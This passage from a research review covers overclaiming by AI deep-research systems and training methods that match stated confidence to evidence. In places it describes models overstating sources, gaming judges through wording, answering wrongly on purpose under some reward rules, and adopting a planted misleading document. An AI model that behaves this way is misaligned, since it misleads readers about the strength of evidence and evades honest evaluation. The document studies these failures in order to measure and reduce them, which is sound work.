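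One likely cause of smoothing is that the systems rarely open the pages they cite. On the largest test set, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two-thirds of their reports, they opened none. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for a study's limitations. The figure for Sonnet 5 is less certain because its search tool returns encrypted page text, so the researchers could not see how much the model had read.

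Opening the cited pages isn't enough to prevent overstatement. QUEST visited 74% of its cited pages on the same test set but still overstated more than half of its conclusions. A separate model extracted only the parts of each page relevant to QUEST's search, and could easily have left out contrary findings.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again under different conditions. In some runs, they gave the model the full text of every document its original report had cited and turned off web search. In some, they told it to state the setting of each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion and avoid conclusive language that the sources did not warrant. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

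| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Both measures together cut the rate by more than half, and neither did nearly as well alone. A model can't report a limitation it has never been shown, and it may omit one it has been shown unless told to include it. The improved reports were 30–40% longer but contained slightly fewer conclusions, which often kept their main point. For example, one report on how a model can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks had rejected permanently freezing any part of the model. The new version still advised protecting old knowledge but listed freezing as one option, and its score improved from 4 to 1.

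The instructions in this experiment closely resemble the judge's criteria, so some of the improvement could come from wording that raises the judge's scores without giving readers a more accurate picture.

Full documents also take a lot of compute to process. In a separate test, the researchers asked both models to revise their reports using only the evidence that SmoothScore had extracted, which was a tenth to a fifth as long as the full documents. Scores on expert-written guides rose at least as much as they did when the models used the full documents. Those guides measure overall quality, so it remains unknown whether using only the extracted evidence also reduces smoothing.

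### What other checks catch

SmoothScore examines only a report's main conclusions. Two other audits check individual statements and citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems in August 2025. For each answer, it built two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. Comparing the grids reveals wrong citations and statements that none of the listed sources support.

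Among the deep research systems, the share of relevant statements without support ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. Unlike the other methods here, DeepTRACE also measures balance directly. On debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, 55–95% of the deep research answers gave only one side. An LLM judge filled in the grid of supporting sources, and its decisions correlated with human ones at only 0.62.

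In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by checking whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of citations passed the factual check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Some failures may be unfair to the models, because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

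They also varied how many times a model could search or open a page. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This can be consistent with the separate finding that full documents reduce smoothing, because more searching gives a model more sources to keep track of, while full documents let it read more of the sources it already has.

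Neither audit isolates disagreement between the sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a response into atomic claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. They then compute two scores:

> conflict count = (claims with both supporting and contradicting documents) / (all claims)

> conflict ratio = average over all claims of (contradicting documents) / (supporting + contradicting documents)

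A claim with three supporting documents and one contradicting document counts as conflicted, and its ratio is 0.25. Lower scores are better.

Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 disputed topics and asked for short reports. About half of the claims were conflicted, and instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement changed that share by less than two percentage points. The counting method may have hidden some of the instructions' benefit, because it can split a sentence such as "A found an effect, but B did not" into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the sentence describes the disagreement correctly.

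ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, so an unreliable website can cause a well-established claim to be marked as in conflict. Deep research systems have trouble weighing sources too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one misleading document among the sources available to such systems. The share of reports that adopted its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7% on average, although all five models that checked the planted documents directly had recognised them as misleading.

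| Method | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothScore, by Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusions that go beyond the cited documents taken together | Errors in minor statements |
| DeepTRACE, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | One-sided answers, unsupported statements and wrong citations | A balanced, well-cited answer with too strong a conclusion |
| Citation checks, by Onweller and colleagues | Broken links, irrelevant pages and citations that do not support their sentence | Claims without citations, and contrary evidence in other sources |
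| ConflictScore, by Liu and colleagues | Claims that some documents support and others contradict | A conclusion that is too broad but that no document contradicts |

All four methods start from the sources that a system found or received, so they can miss evidence outside those sources. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes correcting for this by predicting which way each candidate document points and adjusting for the agent's probability of choosing that document. On questions from systematic reviews, this correction estimated the overall direction of the candidate documents with 9.2% less error than averaging only the documents the agent had read.

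### Stating certainty in medical answers

Researchers can test more directly in medicine whether a synthesis states the right certainty, because Cochrane reviewers have already graded the evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the reviews' findings. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models tested, answered 62% correctly. Accuracy fell as the certainty of the evidence fell, and all the models' answers were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the reviewers were.

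Agents that must find the studies themselves face a harder task. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) blocked access to the reviews and compared the agents' conclusions with the reviewers', fact by fact. The best of eight systems had an F1 score of 0.337 out of 1. That score also penalises omissions, so it doesn't measure overclaiming.

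The most recent test, *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), checks the certainty an answer names separately from the certainty its wording expresses. It used 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight agents searched the medical literature and answered each question three times. An LLM judge checked, among other things, whether the answer named a GRADE certainty level within one step of the review's and whether its wording matched the review's level: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

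The agents named an acceptable certainty level in 96–98% of their attempts, but their wording failed to match the evidence in 19–33%. Of the answers with wrong wording, 78% were too strong. A typical overstatement called the evidence low-certainty and then stated plainly that the treatment "makes little or no difference". Even when agents had read the review, 18% of their answers were worded too strongly.

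Wording failures were most common for low-certainty evidence (48% of attempts) and moderate-certainty evidence (29%), where the answer needs a hedge. They were much rarer for high-certainty evidence (10%) and very-low-certainty evidence (5%). A system could therefore label a claim correctly and still mislead a reader who pays more attention to the wording than to the label.

These results are preliminary. Gumus drafted the scoring criteria alone, and physicians have not yet graded any answers. A second LLM judge found almost the same rate of wording failures, but both judges applied the same criteria. Nearly half of the answers judged to be worded too strongly were plain statements of "little or no difference", and it is debatable whether those should count as overclaiming. The test included no leading commercial models, so their rates could be quite different.

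The agents' errors changed when Gumus hid the reviews and any research published after the reviewers' search. Of 17 failed answers examined in detail, 10 stated a lower certainty than the review did and 2 overclaimed. Those 10 reported the available evidence faithfully, but the agents could not see the reviewers' rating. When the reviews were available, 2.3% of answers failed overall if the agent had read the relevant review, compared with 29.8% if the agent never found it.

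## Can training make stated confidence match accuracy?

Training can bring a language model's stated confidence much closer to how often it is right, at least on questions like those it was trained on. The benefit shrinks on unfamiliar material. Some methods instead train the model to state its internal confidence, which may itself be inaccurate. Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, plus one large test on biological experiments.

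### Why ordinary training discourages doubt

When developers train a model to reason, they often give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Training therefore makes the model more likely to guess on such questions, even though about 80% of its guesses would be wrong.

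Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a blank scores zero, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing beats leaving a blank only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Training with such a penalty can therefore teach a model when to answer, but it does not reward the model for telling readers which of its answers are 76% likely to be right and which are 99% likely.

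Right-or-wrong grading also does not train a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy, because the reward does not depend on how sure the model sounds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which initially well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

Training on people's preferences can add to the problem. If people comparing two equally accurate answers tend to pick the more confident one, the model learns to sound confident. This may explain the emphatic wording reported in the earlier work that Belem and colleagues cite. But preference training doesn't make every measure of confidence worse. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the confidence such models stated was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

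### A reward that depends on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

> reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), averaged over many answers. Lower is better, and a model that states 0.5 every time scores 0.25 regardless of how many answers it gets right.

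To see what this reward encourages, let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

> expected reward = *p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for any difference between *q* and *p*. The model therefore does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*². A *proper scoring rule* is a rule for scoring probabilities in which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

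| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The reward for each answer depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, so training doesn't require knowing *p*, the true chance of being right. Over many similar questions, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's success rate. But the incentive to correct small errors is weak, because stating 80% when the true chance is 70% lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

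RLCR still rewards accuracy. When a model accurately states its confidence *p*, its average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. If the reward were only the negative squared gap, a model could get a perfect score by choosing an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, doing this earns 0, the lowest average reward for a calibrated answer.

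Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can again give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty for a confident error. Under this score, an answer with probability *p* of being right and accurately stated confidence would earn *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average. This is negative when *p* is between 0 and about 65%, so on hard questions the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

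### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained a second copy of the model for correctness alone.

*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Answers are sorted into ten bands by stated confidence, and the gap in each band is the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers. Bands with more answers count for more in the average. The last two columns show results on six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

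| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures, both here and on the other datasets. The trained model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error.

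Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to reflect. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even without this analysis, and skipping it shortened the model's answers by more than half.

On unfamiliar datasets, however, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Its confidence on these datasets was also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidence in the competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

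Results on mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, accuracy was about 73% with either reward, but RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Before RLCR, briefly fine-tuning the model on examples of how to analyse uncertainty lowered the error further, to 0.08. But the fine-tuning evidently weakened some of the model's other abilities, as its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

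### Weighing scientific evidence

An assistant that summarises research has to weigh findings that point in different directions. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a dataset called EDB-Bio to test this, with 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The hypotheses cover three areas:

- whether a drug changes the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell
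- whether a type of cancer cell depends on a gene
- whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a particular direction

For each hypothesis, the model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and states the probability that the hypothesis holds. Scientists have already tested the hypothesis, but the model does not see the result. The results the model reads would be labeled "measured", and the probability it states would be labeled "predicted".

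Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and called them Ibis0. Two versions state a probability in text, one immediately and one after reasoning, and were trained with a reward based on the Brier score. They need no separate reward for correctness because the hypothesis is fixed, so the model can't switch to an easier one. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained with the logarithmic score. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks true hypotheses above false ones.

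| Model | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning | 0.297 | 70.4% |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.207 | 73.3% |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 77.3% |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 82.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but the probabilities they stated were too low overall, so their Brier scores were worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The researchers selected hypotheses so that half of them held, but only about 9% of results in the underlying drug data are statistically significant, so a low starting probability would be reasonable for anyone who didn't know about the selection. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

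Igoe and colleagues also corrected the stated probabilities afterwards, using a two-parameter formula fitted to hypotheses with known outcomes. This cut the Brier score to 0.200 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of their deficit came from the scale of their probabilities. The same correction brought the Ibis0 classifier to 0.171, so training had also improved its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. This kind of correction works only in fields with known outcomes.

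### Calibration transferred, but judgement did not

To find out what a model learns that is useful in a new field, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. They split the Brier score into three parts:

> Brier score = calibration term − separation term + base-rate term

The calibration term is the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, averaged over bands of stated probability. The separation term measures how much the share of true hypotheses varies from band to band. The base-rate term depends only on how many hypotheses are true and is 0.25 here. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a perfect 0 for calibration but also 0 for separation, because all the hypotheses fall into one band.

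The last two columns of the table show how much of the improvement from training on all three areas remained when the classifier was not trained on the area in question.

| Area left out of training | Brier score | Brier score with all areas | Calibration gain kept | Separation gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependence | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
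| Genetic associations | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

The classifier had learned how extreme its probabilities should be, but almost nothing that helped it tell which hypotheses in a new area were likely to be true. In two of the three areas, it did no better than assigning every hypothesis a probability of 50%.

Even the transfer of calibration may be largely due to the test's design. As Igoe and colleagues acknowledge, all three areas had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. A model that had only learned that about half of all hypotheses are true would therefore seem well calibrated in the third area too. In the original drug data, where far fewer results are significant, the same assumption would make it badly overconfident. A developer who moves a calibrated model to a new field should check whether it is still calibrated there and whether it can tell strong claims from weak ones.

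A model can also score well overall while handling individual findings poorly. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's stated odds with how far it should have. Before training, Qwen3 without reasoning overreacted by a factor of about eight on a logarithmic scale. For example, a result that justified moving from 50% to 56% would have moved it to about 85%. Ibis0 without reasoning moved its odds by close to the right amount. The classifier, which had the best Brier score, still moved more than twice as far as it should have. Random variation between samples explains some of the measured overreaction in the models that state probabilities in text, but not in the classifier, which always gives the same output for the same input.

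### Confidence for each sentence of a long answer

A research summary contains many claims, so a single confidence score for the whole text would be of little use. In an early attempt at a solution, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to include phrases such as "I believe", or a percentage, in their answers. In *LoVEC* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say these phrases are easy for people to read but hard for software to process. They instead trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence.

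LoVeC trains a model to give each sentence a confidence number and rewards it according to how closely that number matches a factuality score. A language model assigns the score after comparing the sentence with web pages or a Wikipedia article. The model being trained receives no penalty for writing a false sentence if it gives the sentence a low number, so a summariser built this way would also need a rule for removing or flagging low-confidence sentences.

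LoVeC training cut Llama 3 8B's Brier score from 0.209 to 0.085 when the model scored sentences in fixed biographies, even though it had been trained on a different dataset. Fine-tuning on examples alone reached only 0.166. LoVeC was about 20 times as fast as a leading method that generates several answers and compares them. GPT-4o graded the sentences in these tests, so the scores partly reflect its judgement.

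One example suggests why fine-tuning on examples did worse than training with rewards. Given a false sentence about the AI model MiniGPT4, the version trained with rewards gave the highest probability to a score of 2, followed by 3 and 4. The fine-tuned version gave the highest probability to 0, followed by 10. It had learned which numbers tend to appear after sentences, but not that 0 and 10 are opposites.

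LoVeC's reward uses the logarithmic score, which can reward deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informative answers, among other things, and found that their models' answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. The danger Damani and colleagues identified is therefore a reason to monitor accuracy during training, but it doesn't prove that a logarithmic reward will fail.

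### Matching the model's own confidence

All the methods so far compare confidence with the truth. Another line of research asks whether a model's wording matches its own internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, estimated that confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and counting how often the new answers agreed with each statement in the original. An LLM judge rated how decisive the statement sounded, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer with *N* statements is

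> match = 1 − (1/*N*) × sum of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes "Obama was born in 1961" without a hedge, and 12 of 20 new answers it gives to the same question agree. The sentence's decisiveness is 1, the model's internal confidence is 0.6, and the match between them is 0.6. "Obama was possibly born in 1961" would probably match better, even though the year is correct.

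Without special instructions, 16 models had average scores of 0.36 to 0.54 across ten datasets. The scores give equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would get about 0.5. Asking the models to express uncertainty, using the best simple request for each dataset, raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, and the hedges they added often carried little information. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness did not correlate significantly with average internal confidence across datasets and prompts. A model can thus learn to sound cautious without hedging its doubtful claims more than its solid ones.

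Methods designed to make confidence match the truth didn't reliably improve the match between models' wording and their internal confidence. Liu and colleagues tried three such methods with four models, and two of the methods reduced that match from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

Liu and colleagues' own method, MetaFaith, involves no training or reward. It adds an instruction that describes the model as good at judging its own confidence and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a plain request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with MetaFaith. Liu and colleagues credit the description of self-awareness, but the model scored 0.68 to 0.69 with only the hedging advice, so most of the improvement came from telling it how to hedge.

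*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, does use training. Models attached a confidence number to every sentence, and the main reward was for numbers that matched the model's consistency across its sampled answers. Accuracy, calibration and format counted for less. The model also had to predict how well its numbers would match. Training gave extra weight to answers that did better than average on the main goal and whose predictions were accurate.

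Training on only 2,000 questions raised the average match across ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Without the extra weighting, the same training reached 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. A second model then turned the confidence numbers into hedges, which preserved nearly all of the gain. GPT-5 scored 0.61 on the same datasets, even with MetaFaith's instructions.

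These gains in self-consistency did not always make internal confidence more accurate. For Qwen3-8B, the extra weighting improved the Brier score of the model's internal confidence from 0.26 to 0.19. For Llama, it worsened the score from 0.20 to 0.26, even though the match between stated and internal confidence improved.

A model's stated confidence can match its internal confidence without matching its accuracy. For example, a model that endorsed the exponential time hypothesis in all 20 samples before the hypothesis was refuted could have sounded certain, matched its internal confidence perfectly and still been wrong. Training for this match can make a model express uncertainty it would otherwise omit, but it can't add uncertainty where the model has none. For a summariser, stated confidence trained this way is more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of whether a claim is true.

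### Rewriting hedges after the fact

Developers can also adjust the wording of a finished answer. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in three steps, without rewarding or retraining the model that wrote the answer:

1. **Estimate how sure the answer sounds.** Several language models rate it, and the spread of their ratings stands in for disagreement among readers.
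2. **Correct the estimate.** A formula fitted to earlier answers, each known to be right or wrong, adjusts the average rating. If answers that sound 95% certain are right only 60% of the time, it lowers the target to 60%.
3. **Rewrite the answer.** The system looks up hedges that readers would be expected to interpret as about 60% certain, and another language model works them into the text.

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions. Calibration improved by up to 58%, and a second measure, which they call faithfulness, improved by up to 66%, with the best results on questions similar to those used to fit the formula. Faithfulness measures how much a reader would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth, so a lower score is better. The score is worst when a wrong answer sounds certain and readers agree that it does.

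"Faithful" means something different in each line of work. Yeh and colleagues use it for agreement with the truth, and both papers led by Liu use it for agreement with the model's internal confidence. In summarization research, it means that a summary agrees with its source.

The third meaning can conflict with the other two. For example, the invented transport office forecast that congestion would fall by a fifth by 2035 if most drivers used its service. A model that gives this a 30% chance might write that congestion "could possibly" fall by a fifth. That wording may be well calibrated, but it attributes to the office a doubt it never expressed. The summary should report the forecast as strongly as the office made it, with its condition, and put any doubt from the model in a separate sentence. An automatic system for rewriting hedges must identify whose confidence each sentence describes.

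### What a calibrated 90% leaves out

Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of these claims.

| Claim | What could make it wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A new paper's proof of a theorem about traffic is valid | A gap in the argument | Check the proof, ideally by computer |
| In a trial, 412 drivers who received advice spent 7% less time driving than a comparison group | A mistake in the data or the analysis | Reanalyse the data |
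| Congestion will fall by a fifth by 2035 | Anything that changes traffic before then | Wait |

The number is the same in every row, but readers need to use the claims differently. If the proof is valid, they could rely on the theorem wherever its assumptions hold. The trial result would describe only those drivers, even if the analysis is perfect. Calibration rewards can't teach this difference because they depend only on the stated confidence and the outcome. A model could call all three claims "proven" and earn the same reward. Teaching it to choose the right status label would take a separate reward.

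These rewards also need an outcome to compare with the stated confidence. The forecast won't have one until 2035, so developers would have to train on older forecasts whose dates have passed. An open question has no known outcome. If nobody has studied whether the savings last, a model might say there is a 50% chance they do. A reader could easily take that to mean that studies have found evidence on both sides.

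## How could a model be trained to attach the labels?

A developer could fine-tune a model on summaries that carry status labels, reward it for choosing the right label, or have a separate program choose the label from a record of the evidence. Researchers have tried all three methods with related labels, such as "supported" and "not enough information". None of the systems described here outputs the labels "proven", "measured", "predicted" and "unknown", so using the methods for those four labels is still only a design.

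### The closest trained systems

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions from several documents and tag each sentence of its answer. Each tag identifies the source sentences and how the answer sentence uses them. A *quotation* copies or closely paraphrases a source, a *compression* condenses information from it, and an *inference* states a conclusion that follows from it.

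These tags do not show what kind of support a claim has, since a quoted forecast and a quoted theorem would both be tagged as quotations. But readers could at least see from an "inference" tag that the assistant drew the conclusion itself.

GPT-4o proposed the tags for the training data, and people checked them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 12,540 answers and then used reinforcement learning on another 5,256. One part of the reward measured how closely the text matched a reference answer, and the other measured tag accuracy. A tag counted as correct only if the document, the sentence and the relation all matched. In the table, BLEU measures word overlap with the reference answer.

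| Version | Tag accuracy (F1) | BLEU | LLM judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 35.6 | 2.25 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then tag reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning, then text reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Nearly all the improvement in tags came from fine-tuning. Rewarding only the tags made them even more accurate but damaged the text, so a developer who rewards status labels should also score the summary around them.

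GenProve also outscored much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (42.9) and GPT-5 (17.9). The comparison favours GenProve because it had learned the dataset's conventions from thousands of examples. All the models tagged quotations more accurately than inferences. In a typical error, a model identified relevant evidence but mislabelled how the answer used it.

A model can also learn to mark its own uncertainty. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, trained four small models from scratch on synthetic text whose reasoning steps included symbols for "certain" and "uncertain". The researchers then asked the models about 500 Wikipedia topics. The largest model's factual score averaged 0.50 when "certain" symbols dominated its reasoning and 0.41 when "uncertain" symbols did. The two middle-sized models showed the same pattern, but the smallest, with 56 million parameters,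 did not. These marks describe the model's own knowledge, so they could accompany a status label but not replace it.

### Fine-tuning on labelled summaries

To fine-tune a model on the four status labels, a developer could take these steps:

1. Choose papers from several fields that mix theorems, findings, forecasts and open questions.
2. Have people label the atomic claims in each paper and record the details each label has to carry.
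3. Write summaries in which every claim keeps its label and details.
4. Train the model to produce the labelled summary from the paper.
5. Test it on a field that was absent from the training data.

Some papers label their own claims, which could supply part of the training labels. For example, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) sorts its claims into formal results, empirical claims and informal arguments. It notes that a computer has checked the formal results, but that this check doesn't show whether the definitions fit real systems. Annotators would still need to check such labels, since authors can overstate what they have shown.

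Fine-tuning on scientific text without status labels is unlikely to be enough. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared seven scientifically fine-tuned models with general-purpose ones, including the models they were built from. Each model wrote a paragraph from memory about each of 2,500 scientific concepts. The fine-tuned models were slightly less factually accurate overall and gave fewer valid citations.

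The study used two proxies for overclaiming: how certain the text sounded, which Pei and Jurgens's estimator scored from 1 to 6, and the model's internal certainty, based on the probability it gave to each token it wrote. The median wording score was 4.87 for the fine-tuned models and 4.84 for the general ones. The typical token probability was about 86% for the fine-tuned models and 88% for the general ones. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models are less confident internally but more assertive in wording, perhaps because they have picked up the style of scientific papers.

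The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference in wording is tiny, and the averages for individual models show the full pattern in only three of the seven pairs. The researchers also caution that nobody has shown that either measure detects overclaiming. Neither compares a claim with its evidence, so a model that correctly stated a theorem without hedging would appear to overclaim more than one that hedged it needlessly.

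### Rewarding the right label

In reinforcement learning, the reward would depend on whether the model gave each claim the correct label. Unlike a calibration reward, this reward can be calculated before anyone knows whether a forecast came true. For example, the correct label for the transport office's forecast is "predicted", whatever happens by 2035.

*Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to search for evidence and label a claim "support", "refute" or "not enough information". A correct "not enough information" label earns 2 points. A correct "support" or "refute" label earns 2 points only if the model also found every piece of evidence on a prepared list. It earns 1 point if the model found more than half of the list and none otherwise, which discourages guessing.

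A correct "not enough information" earns 2 points however much evidence the model has found, which could encourage the model to give up too soon. Suppose the model has found 60% of the evidence it would need for "support", and it gives "support" a 50% chance of being correct and "not enough information" a 40% chance. Answering "support" would earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, while answering "not enough information" would earn 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, even though it is less likely to be correct.

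A proof checker can supply part of the reward for the label "proven". *VeriLogic* (2026) gives separate scores for a model's judgement, its formal proof and the agreement between them. A model that correctly judges that a statement follows from the premises but submits a proof that fails earns 1 for the judgement and 0 for the other two. A failed proof also does not count as verification that the answer is "unknown". Both rules would suit status labels, because a true statement without a valid proof should not be labelled "proven", and one failed search for a proof does not show that the answer is unknown to the field.

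### A four-label reward, worked by hand

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model reads the claim that drivers who each take the quickest route spend at most a third more time than necessary. It cannot reliably classify this as a theorem, a finding or a forecast from a simulation, so it assigns a probability of 60% to "proven", 10% to "measured", 30% to "predicted" and 0% to "unknown".

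A four-way Brier score adds up the squared gaps between these probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Subtracting the sum from 1 turns it into a reward:

> reward = 1 − sum of (stated probability − correct value)²

If the correct label is "proven", the gaps are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.26, so the reward is 0.74. The table compares the honest answer with one that puts 100% on "proven", assuming the model's probabilities are accurate.

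| Correct label | Chance | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for 100% "proven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 60% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Measured | 10% | −0.26 | −1.00 |
| Predicted | 30% | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.46** | **0.20** |

Honesty pays better on average because this is a proper scoring rule, like the one in RLCR.

This reward trains the model to state its probabilities, but a summary has to show one label, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A developer could list a penalty for each mistake in a table. The penalties here are invented, and the one for calling a forecast "proven" is ten times the one for calling a theorem "predicted".

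| Correct label | Cost of "proven" | Cost of "measured" | Cost of "predicted" | Cost of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Measured | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

With the probabilities from the example, the average cost of each label is:

- "proven": 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.4
- "measured": 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.8
- "predicted": 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7
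- "unknown": 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7

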